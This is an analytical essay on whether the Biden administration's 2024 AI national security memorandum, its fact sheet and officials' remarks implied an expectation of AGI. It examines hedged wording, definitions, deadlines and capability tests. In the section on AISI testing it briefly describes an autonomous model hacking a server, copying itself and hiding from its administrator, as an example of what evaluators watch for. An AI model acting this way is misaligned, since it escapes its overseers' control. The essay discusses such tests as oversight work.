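# What the Biden administration's 2024 national security statements said about the arrival of AGI

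## Who spoke for the administration on AI in 2024, and in what terms

President Joe Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, hereafter the memorandum; Biden 2024) on 24 October 2024, three months before his term ended. He ordered the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and a range of civilian departments to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) faster and to protect American AI companies from foreign spies. He also gave an office in the Commerce Department the job of testing the most powerful models for dangerous abilities. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, presented the memorandum the same day in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington (the NDU speech), and the Commerce Department added its own remarks in November.

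The administration made these statements while prominent people in the AI industry were publicly predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be only a few years off. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do nearly any cognitive task as well as a person. The memorandum does not use the term, so readers have to infer from other wording whether Biden's officials expected AGI, and how soon. That requires knowing who was speaking and what their terms meant.

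### The speakers

Biden's views on AI reached the public mostly through documents that his staff drafted. The most important before the memorandum was Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.8 of the order put the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy in charge of an interagency process to write the memorandum. The finished text went to 26 addressees, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Wording that many agencies review tends to keep the claims nobody objects to. A bold prediction in such a text would therefore carry more weight than the same prediction in a speech, but the lack of one is weak evidence about what any single official believed.

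Jake Sullivan was Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs (APNSA) and headed the National Security Council staff, the White House body that coordinates foreign, military and intelligence policy. In his speech *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) told an audience of officers, diplomats and intelligence professionals that he had had to grapple with AI since he took the job. He said the experts he consulted disagreed widely about what to expect next.

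Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, spoke both as a promoter of the AI industry and as head of the department that dealt most directly with its companies. In the 2023 order, Biden had told her to collect reports from firms training very large models. Her department also administered the controls on exports of advanced chips to China and housed the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tested frontier models with their developers' consent. In the memorandum, Biden made AISI the government's main point of contact for private AI developers.

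Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, was the least known of the four and the closest to the technical detail. He held the post from June 2023 to January 2025, according to *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (Legal Tech News, 2025). The Berkman Klein Center's profile *Ben Buchanan* describes his task as coordinating the administration's actions on AI. He had earlier been director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, and had taught at Georgetown University before joining the White House, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Ben Buchanan*. He had also already published his views on AI and cybersecurity in books.

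Some of the plainest explanations came from two "senior administration officials" who briefed reporters by video call on the evening before the release. The White House transcript, *Background Press Call* (2024), does not name them. Their remarks are good evidence of the message the White House wanted reporters to take away, but poor evidence of what anyone privately expected.

### From Executive Order 14110 to January 2025

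Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.8 required two of his aides to submit a proposed memorandum to him by 26 July 2024. The memorandum was to guide the armed forces and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, with risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety, and to direct action against adversaries' use of AI. Section 4.8 did not require a forecast, but elsewhere in the order Biden told the Energy Department to build testing tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do.

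Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold talks on AI risk. American experts met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, as Sullivan later recounted, while the administration was still drafting its memorandum. In June Maher Bitar, a senior member of the National Security Council staff, said that the memorandum would be addressed "to many audiences at once" and that part of it would stay secret, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Officials also told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had directly inspired them. CSIS cites as an example NSC-68, the 1950 document that recommended a massive American arms build-up against the Soviet Union. CSIS calls the analogy imperfect because Biden was not proposing an arms build-up,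 but the choice of model suggests that the drafters thought AI had comparable strategic importance.

The memorandum appeared on 24 October 2024 with a framework on how agencies may and may not use AI. One part of the memorandum, an annex, is classified. Officials on the press call said the annex mainly addresses threats from adversaries, which matches the memorandum's one-sentence description. The public does not know whether the annex assesses how fast AI would advance.

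The administration had little time left to carry out its own orders. The day after Biden signed the memorandum, McKenzie (2024) pointed out in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* that most of its deadlines fell after he would leave office. Buchanan was still explaining the policy in public on 9 December, at an event transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and rescinded Executive Order 14110 the same day, according to NIST's page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum lasted until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

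### AGI, transformative capability and frontier AI

AGI has no agreed definition, but in its plain sense it means AI that can do nearly any cognitive task about as well as a person or better. The journalist Ezra Klein, who interviewed Buchanan in 2025, used a slightly stricter definition in his description of the episode, Metacast's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, where AGI is a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. Others use stricter definitions still. A forecast that looks reckless under a strict definition may be quite ordinary under a loose one, so it matters which definition a speaker is using.

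One official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, did use the term "AGI" in 2024. The commission reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China, and it sent its annual report on 19 November, according to the transmittal letter in its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress should fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Its definition of AGI is strange because it begins with systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, then adds that these would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first condition and still fall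 well short of the second.

The commission is not part of the administration, and it reported almost four weeks after the memorandum. Its recommendation shows that the term was respectable enough for a government body to print and that Biden's drafters were free to use it, but not that they avoided it because they doubted AGI would come. A president who orders an agency to test something has to describe something the agency can find, while a commission that advises Congress can name a goal and leave the details for later.

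Transformative capability is a broader idea than AGI. It covers AI that could change the economy, science or the military balance as much as the largest past technologies did, whether or not the system is general. In the NDU speech, Sullivan compared AI to electrification, nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet. A program that could break into almost any computer network but do nothing else would be transformative in this sense but would not be AGI. An official who predicted that AI would transform warfare was therefore not necessarily predicting AGI.

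The administration's preferred term was "frontier AI". One of the unnamed officials on the press call defined it as the capabilities that came out of the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, and the large language models built on it. CSIS made the same distinction, comparing frontier models, which handle a wide variety of tasks, with the systems that dominated military planning from 2012 to 2022, which were each built for one job, such as recognising faces or steering vehicles.

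Section 7 of Biden's memorandum formally defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system whose performance is "near the cutting-edge", judged by its scores on well-known public benchmarks (standard tests) or by comparable assessments of reasoning, science and overall capability. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends on how it compares with other general-purpose systems. Suppose the best model today scores 60 on an agreed test. It would no longer be a frontier model if the best model two years later scored 95, but it would still be one if progress had stalled at 60. The definition sets no score at which a frontier model becomes AGI, so even a system that outperformed every human at every task would be classed as a frontier model.

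With this approach, an order to test frontier models stays current without amendment, and nobody has to guess in advance which score will matter. But it also means that the term "frontier AI" implies no forecast, so an official could use it while expecting either AGI in 2027 or a plateau.

A year earlier, in Executive Order 14110, Biden had instead defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by whether it performed dangerous tasks at a high level or could easily be modified to do so. His examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automated discovery of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Until the commerce secretary set better criteria, the duty to report to the government applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained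 mainly on biological sequences. The memorandum takes over the order's definitions, so this term, based on fixed levels of capability, remained available alongside the relative one. Crossing the order's thresholds would not have counted as reaching AGI either, because they measured danger and computing, and a model could help an amateur make a pathogen while being mediocre at most office work.

### What company insiders were forecasting

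People in and around the AI companies were more open about when AGI might arrive. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that spring, published an essay, *Situational Awareness*, that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was possible within a few thousand days, though it might take longer. In October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. He disliked the term AGI and wrote instead about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

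Even these forecasts came with qualifications, and they gave different dates. Two thousand days is about five and a half years and four thousand is about eleven, so Altman's range reaches into the 2030s. All three men also stood to benefit commercially if people believed AI would advance quickly. Officials could also hear such opinions in person, as Sullivan listed lab chief executives and researchers among the people he had met over four years in office.

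### What capability, by when, and how sure

A reader can compare the administration's statements by what capability each speaker expects, by when, and with how much certainty. A near-term claim places a stated capability or effect within a few years. A hedge limits a claim through a verb such as "may" or "could", attribution to someone else, or an admission of uncertainty.

An invented example is "Some experts believe that AI could match our best intelligence analysts within three years, and we must be ready." The capability is fairly definite, but it covers one profession and falls short of AGI. The date is definite and close. The sentence expresses very little confidence, because "could" makes the event merely possible and "some experts believe" attributes even that possibility to other people. The speaker asserts only that the government must be ready.

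The last clause, "we must be ready," does not show how likely the speaker thinks the event is. A government may prepare for an event because it thinks the event is likely, or because it thinks the event is unlikely but would be very harmful if it were unprepared, as it does with pandemics. If the first four words were cut and "could" became "will," the sentence would read: "AI will match our best intelligence analysts within three years, and we must be ready." The capability and date would be the same, but the speaker would be making a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

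## What the National Security Memorandum says about the future of AI

Nearly everything Biden said in the memorandum about where AI was heading is in section 1, nine lettered paragraphs under the heading "Policy". Most of the later sections are orders to agencies. In section 1, Biden is confident about what had already happened to AI by October 2024 and cautious about what would happen next, though the urgent tone may lead someone skimming it to think he predicted something dramatic within a few years.

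### Paragraphs (a) to (d): what had already changed

Paragraph (a) cites the 2023 executive order that required the memorandum and mentions the classified annex. In paragraph (b) Biden says American security institutions did well in earlier "eras of technological transition", and he lists submarines, aircraft, space systems, radar, the Global Positioning System (GPS) and nuclear propulsion among the results. The paragraph doesn't mention AI, but it comes just before the first paragraph about AI, which invites a comparison. That comparison doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, because the earlier technologies developed at different speeds. Britain first experimented with radar in 1935, and radar played a large part in the air battles of 1940, while GPS took seventeen years to go from its first satellite in 1978 to full operation in 1995.

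In paragraph (c) he calls AI "an era-defining technology", the boldest phrase in the memorandum. He writes in the perfect tense that AI "has emerged" as such a technology and "has demonstrated significant and growing relevance" to national security. Someone who thought AI would barely improve after 2024 could still have agreed, if they expected the tools of 2024 to take years to spread through the economy and the armed forces. He uses weaker verbs for effects that still lay ahead. AI "can offer great benefits" if people use it properly, but if they misuse it, it "could" threaten American security, strengthen authoritarian governments and undermine democratic institutions.

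In paragraph (d), Biden also describes "a paradigm shift within the AI field" that "has occurred", mostly outside government. He means the move from single-purpose systems to frontier models, which need enormous computing power. He says the government "must urgently consider" how this paradigm "could transform the national security mission".

Section 1 of the National Security Memorandum tells the government to urgently consider how AI could transform the "mission", meaning the work that the agencies do. "Transform" is the strongest verb the section applies to AI's future, but it is qualified by "could", and the urgency applies only to considering the change. Still, the government is told to consider how AI could transform the mission, not whether it could, so the memorandum evidently treats the possibility as settled. If analysts stopped reading intercepted messages themselves and only checked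 summaries written by a model, an intelligence agency's work would be transformed, but the military balance might not change, because rival agencies could do the same.

### The four drivers in paragraph (e)

Paragraph (e) comes closest to a forecast. In it, Biden writes that "Predicting technological change with certainty is impossible", but that the "foundational drivers" behind recent progress, of which he lists four, "show little sign of abating".

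- **"Compounding algorithmic improvements."** An algorithm here is the recipe for training or running a model. A better recipe reaches the same performance with less computing. The gains compound because each one applies on top of all the earlier ones, so three improvements that each halve the computing needed cut it to an eighth.
- **"Increasingly efficient computational hardware."** Newer chips do more calculations for each dollar or each unit of electricity.
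- **"A growing willingness in industry to invest substantially in research and development."** Companies with more money can buy more chips and run them for longer, even if chips do not improve. This driver depends on the mood of investors and could reverse quickly.
- **"The expansion of training data sets."** Models learn from text, code, images and other material, and larger models generally need more of it. People have written only so much good text, so this driver has the most visible ceiling.

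Gains from algorithms, chips and spending multiply together. If, hypothetically, companies tripled their spending on training in one year, chips gave 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms got three times as much out of each calculation, the next model would have 3 × 1.4 × 3, or 12.6, times as much effective computing as the last one. If spending stopped growing, the figure would fall to 4.2. Progress could therefore slow sharply even if none of the three declined.

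All four drivers are inputs. The memorandum presents it as fairly certain that money, chips, data and better methods will keep coming, but makes a much weaker claim about whether AI systems will keep improving as a result: "AI under the current paradigm may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose." To get a forecast of AGI from this paragraph, a reader would have to assume that the inputs keep growing for years, that capability keeps rising with them, and that AI reaches human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks before some input runs out. The paragraph gives some support for the first assumption, hedges on the second, and doesn't mention human performance.

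The memorandum also allows for the possibility that today's AI paradigm will be replaced. Section 7 defines "critical technical artifacts" as information that would let an outsider reproduce a model's abilities cheaply. One example is a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. But the memorandum ties that example to the paradigm "dominant in the AI industry today" and adds that future paradigms may depend on other artifacts.

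The memorandum did not calculate how far the trends it described would go, but some readers did. *Noteworthy* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published line-by-line staff comments on the memorandum the day after its release. Beside paragraph (e), CNAS research associate Caleb Withers wrote that the trends could likely continue. He expected that by 2030 frontier models would be trained with at least 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. That is nearly fourfold growth every year for seven years.

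Withers gave a number and a date, neither of which is in the memorandum, but his number also measures computing rather than what the resulting model could do. He defended the policy as prudent, writing that it would be "reckless to fail to prepare" for dramatic advances, even in areas where models had so far disappointed. This argument does not require the advances to be likely.

### Paragraphs (f) to (i): rivals, tools and speed

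In paragraph (f), Biden warns that if the government does not act with "responsible speed", "it risks losing ground to strategic competitors". That could happen if a rival simply put the models of 2024 to better use than the Pentagon did, so the warning implies nothing about how good AI would become.

Biden's firmest statement about the future in section 1 is in paragraph (g), where he writes that AI "is likely to affect almost all domains with national security significance". The claim is broad, but it doesn't specify how much each domain will change, and even a small change would count. Biden then writes that as AI becomes more general, systems that share a multi-purpose AI capability "may, going forward" do many jobs better than the "individual bespoke tools" agencies had been using.

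For example, an agency that uses separate programs to translate documents, transcribe phone calls and flag changes in satellite photographs might replace all three with a single general model. This kind of software consolidation is the most concrete picture of future AI in section 1. AGI in the usual sense could also do the work of the people who use the tools, but paragraph (g) covers only the tools.

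In paragraph (h), most of which concerns rights and international norms, Biden says that "the AI frontier is moving quickly" and tells the government to "stay attuned" to technical developments. The first statement describes the pace of AI in 2024, and the instruction is consistent with not knowing how long that pace will last. Paragraph (i) lists the memorandum's aims and makes no claim about AI itself.

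### What the unclassified text leaves out

The unclassified text of the memorandum does not use the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", and it gives no date for any capability. The periods of days or years it specifies are deadlines or reporting requirements for agencies. It comes closest to a date in two hedged statements in section 3, which covers the development and safety of American AI. Biden writes there that "current and near-future AI systems could pose significant" risks and, on spending, that competitors "may soon" devote resources to research that American developers cannot match without government support.

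Section 2 includes an instruction to "harness powerful AI". This probably does not have the meaning Amodei gave "powerful AI" in his essay that month, where he used it for something close to AGI. The memorandum does not define the phrase, and uses it for systems that agencies should start adopting at once.

The classified annex limits what anyone can conclude from these omissions. In paragraph (a), Biden describes its subject as additional sensitive issues "including" adversaries' use of AI, so it may cover others too. Section 6 requires agencies to report on their tasks under the annex, so the annex must contain orders as well as analysis. An order to counter a rival's AI would normally rest on an estimate of what that AI could do, and perhaps by when. If officials wrote such an estimate, it may be in the annex or in an intelligence assessment that is also classified.

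### Whether the fact sheet and the press call went further

The fact sheet that the White House released with the memorandum says the memorandum's "fundamental premise" is that progress in the most advanced AI "will have significant implications" for American security and diplomacy "in the near future". That sentence is not in the memorandum, which uses "could" about near-future systems and "may" about continued progress. The fact sheet uses "will" and gives a rough timeframe.

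The fact sheet does go further than the text here, and it does so on another subject too. It says the memorandum "makes" spying on competitors' operations against the American AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority". In the public text, Biden only orders a review of intelligence priorities within 90 days, with recommendations. The stronger order may be in the annex. If it is not, the fact sheet overstated the memorandum, and the "will" in its premise should be read with the same caution.

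Even at face value, the premise falls well short of predicting transformative AI soon. By October 2024 frontier AI already had significant implications for foreign policy. CSIS's examples include the October 2022 controls on exports of chip technology to China, which some allies found hard to accept, and a deal with the United Arab Emirates over data centres that divided American security officials. The premise would have come true if disputes of this kind had continued for another two years with no improvement in the models, so it does not show that the administration expected an upheaval.

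The effect of AI on American military operations would also depend on when the armed forces adopted it. Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, wrote that the best American laboratories might be only 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors, while the Pentagon might be 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI. If that lag persisted, a capability that companies had in 2026 would reach the Pentagon between 2031 and 2036. An official could therefore expect very capable AI within a few years but not expect it to change American military operations until the 2030s.

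Officials on the press call used different wording. According to the White House transcript, one said that the administration's whole approach rested on the premise that frontier AI capabilities "are poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition". "Poised" suggests that the effect is close, but not how close. It is also a little stronger than "could", because it implies that the effect is ready to happen. "Shape" is a modest verb, though, since oil prices, satellite launches and trade disputes all shape competition between great powers, and few people would say that they always transform it.

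Other remarks on the same call were more cautious. Patrick Tucker, a reporter for Defense One, asked about research that found commercial AI tools unreliable, with many false alarms and invented facts. One official answered that "at this stage" the aim was to have pilots and experiments. The other said that experiments would "tease out" which missions suited which systems, according to the White House. These officials expected frontier AI to matter greatly but did not yet know what it would be good for. Those views are compatible, but an official who was sure that systems able to do almost any mental work were two or three years away would have less reason to worry about matching missions to tools.

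Some trade press reports strengthened the message further, making the memorandum seem much bolder than it was. AI News' *President Biden issues first National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), published the day after the release, changed the fact sheet's "near future" to the "immediate future". Payne wrote in *White House makes AI a national security issue* that the memorandum "especially focuses" on the threat from the development of AGI, but nothing in the public text supports that.

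### "Almost certainly" and the probability scale

American intelligence agencies have rules for wording predictions, which makes the memorandum's choice of words easier to judge. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), assigns a range of percentages to each of seven expressions of likelihood. Without such a scale, one reader may take "likely" to mean slightly better than even odds while another takes it to mean nearly certain.

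| Probability | Expression | Alternative expression |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | almost certain(ly) | nearly certain |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |

ODNI's directive *ICD 203* requires an analytic product that expresses a probability to use terms from one of two sets. Neither set includes "may" or "could", which fit almost any probability from 1 to 99 per cent. Analysts should also explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, name the indicators that would change their minds.

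The memorandum does use one expression from the top of the scale. Section 3.2 says that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain" the results of American AI work and turn them to their own security purposes. An intelligence analyst who wrote "almost certainly" would mean a probability of at least 95 per cent. The memorandum uses no term that strong about any future capability of AI. The "likely" in paragraph (g) refers to how many domains AI will affect. The word probably has its ordinary meaning there, because the 55 to 80 per cent chance that the scale assigns to "likely" would be oddly low for a claim so easy to satisfy.

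According to ODNI, the intelligence standards for expressing likelihood apply to finished intelligence products. The memorandum is a policy document, so it did not have to follow them, and nobody can authoritatively convert its wording into percentages. "Almost certainly" may have come from an intelligence assessment, or a drafter may have liked how it sounded.

The contrast still shows that the drafters were willing to be emphatic when they thought they had the evidence. They had plenty on espionage, and the memorandum's next sentence lists insider threats, investment schemes and cyber espionage that competitors had used before. No agency had a comparable record of predicting what AI models would be able to do, so an honest drafter might well have written "may" whether or not they had strong private expectations.

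### How analysts read the text

Think tanks and individual experts published analyses of the memorandum within days. Most read it as a policy on frontier models and competition with China and did not mention AGI.

At CSIS, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston described the memorandum as "squarely concerned with frontier AI models" and read the passage on the paradigm shift in paragraph (d) as its explanation of why these models were urgent. They called frontier AI "a transformative technology", but that was their own summary of the administration's view, and they gave no date. The government had justified its 2022 export controls by citing the Chinese military's use of advanced chips, especially for weapons of mass destruction, and some allies had thought this was not enough reason to reverse 25 years of trade policy. Allen and Goldston thought the memorandum revealed the larger reason, the strategic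 importance of frontier AI itself. If they were right, senior officials had put a high value on future AI systems two years before explaining it in public, though that would be compatible with a wide range of expected dates.

Experts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were more reserved. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow, noted that the memorandum did not name any military applications that frontier models would make possible. He thought their uses in military decision-making and logistics were clear in principle but "have largely yet to be proven". He also pointed out that the memorandum did not discuss the smaller models that run on drones and other equipment, which already had many applications. His colleague Owen Daniels thought that in the near term the memorandum would push agencies to look for new uses of AI.

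In Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert reactions, Bill Drexel, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, welcomed many of the memorandum's measures but thought it leaned too heavily towards frontier models, given "the uncertain returns of that approach for defense". He reported that some critics attributed this emphasis to "tech hype", and wrote that many of the most transformative military uses of AI so far had little to do with frontier models. His criticism that the drafters expected too much is some evidence that informed readers found the text optimistic despite its hedges.

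His colleagues at CNAS were more sympathetic to that optimism. Scharre called paragraph (e) "an important acknowledgment" of the trend towards larger and more general models, and wrote of "enormous geopolitical implications". Withers would watch for models that could keep working towards a goal over long periods without losing track of it, which models in 2024 could not do. He thought this advance "could prove transformative" for autonomous hacking, for experiments with chemical, biological and nuclear materials, and for military research. His account of transformative capability is clearer than anything in the memorandum, and it does not use the term AGI.

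Daniel Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, wrote that the Biden administration took the threat of losing the global AI race seriously, but he found no particular endpoint for that race in the memorandum. In the sense of paragraph (f), a country can lose the race by falling behind in the use of ordinary tools.

Keith Dear, a director at the technology company Fujitsu and a former adviser to the British prime minister, interpreted the memorandum as being about AGI. Writing in Just Security, he said that by far the worst outcome for democracies would be for the Chinese Communist Party or another autocracy to win "the race to Artificial General Intelligence and Superintelligence". He thought the memorandum made this less likely. He also warned Britain that an American victory would leave allies far more dependent on Washington, and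 pointed to the memorandum's promise of "equitable access" to the benefits of AI, which is less than equal access.

Dear quoted the memorandum accurately but supplied the premise about AGI himself. The sentences he quotes are about American leadership and sharing benefits, and they would make sense even if AI never went beyond better chatbots. His reading shows how someone who already expected AGI could fit the memorandum into that expectation, but it is weak evidence about what the drafters expected.

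The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is a better test, because he writes about AI every week, takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously and read the memorandum for signs that the government did too. In *AI #88* he was pleased that the dangers AISI was to test for included models that could automate the development of other dangerous models, writing, "Self-improvement makes the list." He suspected that the drafters used "safety, security and trustworthiness" to cover every kind of concern, including the risk of human extinction, and he complained that the section on international governance left out catastrophic dangers. He thought the plan amounted to "an AI race and cold war against China", and he called most of the rest "a nothingburger".

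## What the memorandum's orders and deadlines assume

Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 tasks that the memorandum requires of agencies. These tasks are indirect evidence of what the drafters expected, because officials seldom spend an agency's time on something they think cannot happen. The most informative are in section 3.3, where Biden told agencies to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

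### The tests in section 3.3

Biden uses the phrase "current and near-future AI systems" three times in section 3.3. He warns that such systems could pose significant risks, tells AISI to help evaluate them, and tells other agencies to run classified tests on them for cyber, nuclear and radiological risks. He never defines "near-future", which could be read to cover several years of models. For the first round of tests, it probably meant models a few weeks or months from release, because AISI was to test models "prior to their public deployment" and a company can only hand over a model it has already trained.

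AISI had 180 days to attempt preliminary tests of at least two frontier models, if companies cooperated. According to Biden, the tests were to assess whether a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models "with such capabilities".

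The cyber and weapons tests made sense for the models of 2024, because a person can do the work while the model helps, and even a weak model gets a meaningful score. For cyber, a tester can give a model a deliberately insecure practice computer and count how many flaws it finds. For weapons, a tester can ask two groups of volunteers to plan a laboratory procedure, one with the model and one without, and compare the plans.

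To behave maliciously on its own, a model would have to pursue a harmful goal through many steps without a person correcting it. It might break into a server, copy itself there and hide from the administrator. Caleb Withers of CNAS had pointed out that the models of 2024 could not pursue a goal for long. Testers could try short versions of the task, but they would mostly be watching for the first model that passed.

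Automating the development of other models is harder still. A model would have to gather data, write and run training code, diagnose failed runs and deploy the finished system. This test fits an expectation of AGI within a few years better than any other order in the memorandum. Many people who forecast AGI that soon think AI systems will speed up AI research, including the development of their own successors, and Zvi Mowshowitz read the order as a reference to self-improvement. But Biden's wording is narrower, because the new models need only have "such capabilities", meaning the dangerous ones earlier in the list. A model that could retrain a freely available model to write computer viruses would qualify without advancing the state of the art.

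Biden also wanted some of the testing done quickly. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop the ability to run "rapid systematic classified testing" for cyber threats. The Energy Department had 180 days to evaluate a frontier model's nuclear and radiological abilities, and had to do so within 30 days of getting access to the model. A slow test would be of little use if companies released a better model every few months. The department was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might make them perform better. Modifying a model shows what a hostile user could get out of it and gives a rough preview of what the next model might do unmodified.

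Biden also gave AISI 180 days to develop or recommend ways of measuring models' abilities in science, mathematics, code generation and general reasoning. Of the memorandum's orders, this one comes closest to tracking progress towards AGI. Biden did not set a score that should cause concern or tell any agency what to do if scores jumped. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI was to pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer. The developer could ignore them because, as Shaw notes, the testing provisions put no duties on companies.

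### What the calendar fits

The deadlines run from 24 October 2024. These are some of the main ones:

| Days | Date | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | A Pentagon and intelligence working group on buying AI |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | A coordination group of chief AI officers from eleven agencies |
| 90 | 22 January 2025 | A review of intelligence priorities; a meeting on faster visas |
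| 120 | 21 February 2025 | Capacity for rapid cyber and nuclear tests |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | AISI's tests of two models, its guidance and its benchmarks |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | First annual reports to the president; a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 540 | 17 April 2026 | Guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer |

Biden left office 88 days after issuing the memorandum. Only the 30-day and 45-day orders came due before then, and the 90-day orders came due two days after he left.

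If the drafters expected AGI by October 2026, the guidance on computer-based biology was due only six months before then. Seven agencies were to report in July 2025, and then every year until at least July 2030, on how they had carried out their orders. Drafters who expected AGI in 2026 might still have wanted those reports, but they would probably have asked for some of them sooner and more often.

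The timetable for biological and chemical weapons is especially slow. Agencies had until 22 May 2025 just to produce a plan for future classified tests. This suggests that the drafters did not expect a model to help an amateur make a pathogen within a year. But the delay also had practical reasons, since the tests needed special facilities and the plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons.

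The memorandum's schedule fits steady progress better, but it fits ordinary bureaucratic practice just as well. Annual reports and repeatable tests are sensible tools if each year's models are somewhat better than the last. However, nearly all the deadlines are multiples of 30 days, and Biden had given his aides 270 days to write the memorandum.

Trump signed the replacement for Biden's memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026, nineteen months after Biden signed his, when AI models were far more capable. According to the White House text, AI "will be among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history, which is much firmer than Biden's "could transform". Yet Trump's main deadlines are 90 and 120 days, which Biden had also used. Trump dropped Biden's longest deadlines, perhaps partly because of greater urgency, but he also gave far fewer orders. His memorandum does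 not use the term AGI either, so the term's absence from Biden's text probably means little.

Some deadlines probably reflected what agencies could already do. According to CSIS, a senior official told reporters that AISI had secured voluntary agreements to test new systems before their release, so testing two models in 180 days was a modest demand. Other orders had no deadline because the White House could not deliver the result alone. Biden told his chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines. Companies would need these facilities quickly to keep training much larger models. The order says "coordinate", according to CSIS, because Congress, states and local governments hold much of the authority.

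### Room for error

Several provisions would have let agencies adjust if AI didn't develop as the drafters expected. AISI could add to the list of risks it tested for. AISI and the Energy Department each had to report every year on whether their testing methods were adequate, so Biden had allowed for the tests missing something.

The memorandum's definition of critical technical artifacts allows that "future paradigms" may rely on different ones. Biden told the committee that screens foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to such artifacts. In 2024 that meant mainly model weights. Under this definition, if companies later found a way to build powerful AI that depended less on weights, the committee could protect whatever had replaced them without waiting for a new memorandum.

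The memorandum's largest provision for change is a separate document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which contains the rules for agencies' own use of AI. Biden required the National Security Council's Deputies Committee to approve the framework and review it periodically. According to CSIS, the drafters kept it separate partly because it would be easier to amend. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* calls the framework released with the memorandum "a first version".

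The framework prohibits some uses of AI and regulates two other kinds, "high-impact" uses and uses that affect federal employees. It prohibits, for example, removing a human from actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. High-impact uses need safeguards such as testing and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards if, for example, they would unacceptably impede critical operations, but cannot delegate that power and must review every waiver each year. The rules apply to all AI, including the older single-purpose systems that the memorandum mostly leaves out.

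In section 4.2, Biden lists nine risks that agencies must manage when they use AI themselves, including discrimination, leaks of sensitive data, poor performance, and staff who trust a system too much. Even a mediocre model could cause any of these, whereas the tests in section 3.3 are mostly about models that are too capable. The sections differ partly because section 4.2 covers the government's own tools, while section 3.3 also covers what criminals or foreign states might do with a company's model. Because of this difference, the orders as a whole don't imply a single expectation about AI's future.

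### Preparing for unlikely events

Governments also prepare for unlikely harms, so Biden's order to test models for nuclear risks does not mean he expected chatbots to help terrorists build a bomb soon. The same is true of the tests of whether models can act autonomously or build other models.

Whether a precaution makes sense depends on its cost as well as the probability of the harm. To use invented figures, if a testing programme cost $10 million a year and reliably prevented a disaster costing $100 billion, it would pay for itself if the chance of the disaster in a given year were above 1 in 10,000. An official who thought the danger remote and one who thought it almost certain would both order the tests. They would disagree only about an expensive precaution, which the first official would refuse to fund.

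The tests Biden ordered were small. He asked for two models, relied on companies to volunteer them, and made every order subject to the money Congress provided. But a president cannot launch a vast programme by memorandum, so the small scale of the tests doesn't show that his officials thought the risk was small. The orders show that the drafters thought autonomous, model-building AI was at least likely enough to justify some staff time. They may have thought it was much more likely.

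### The memorandum after January 2025

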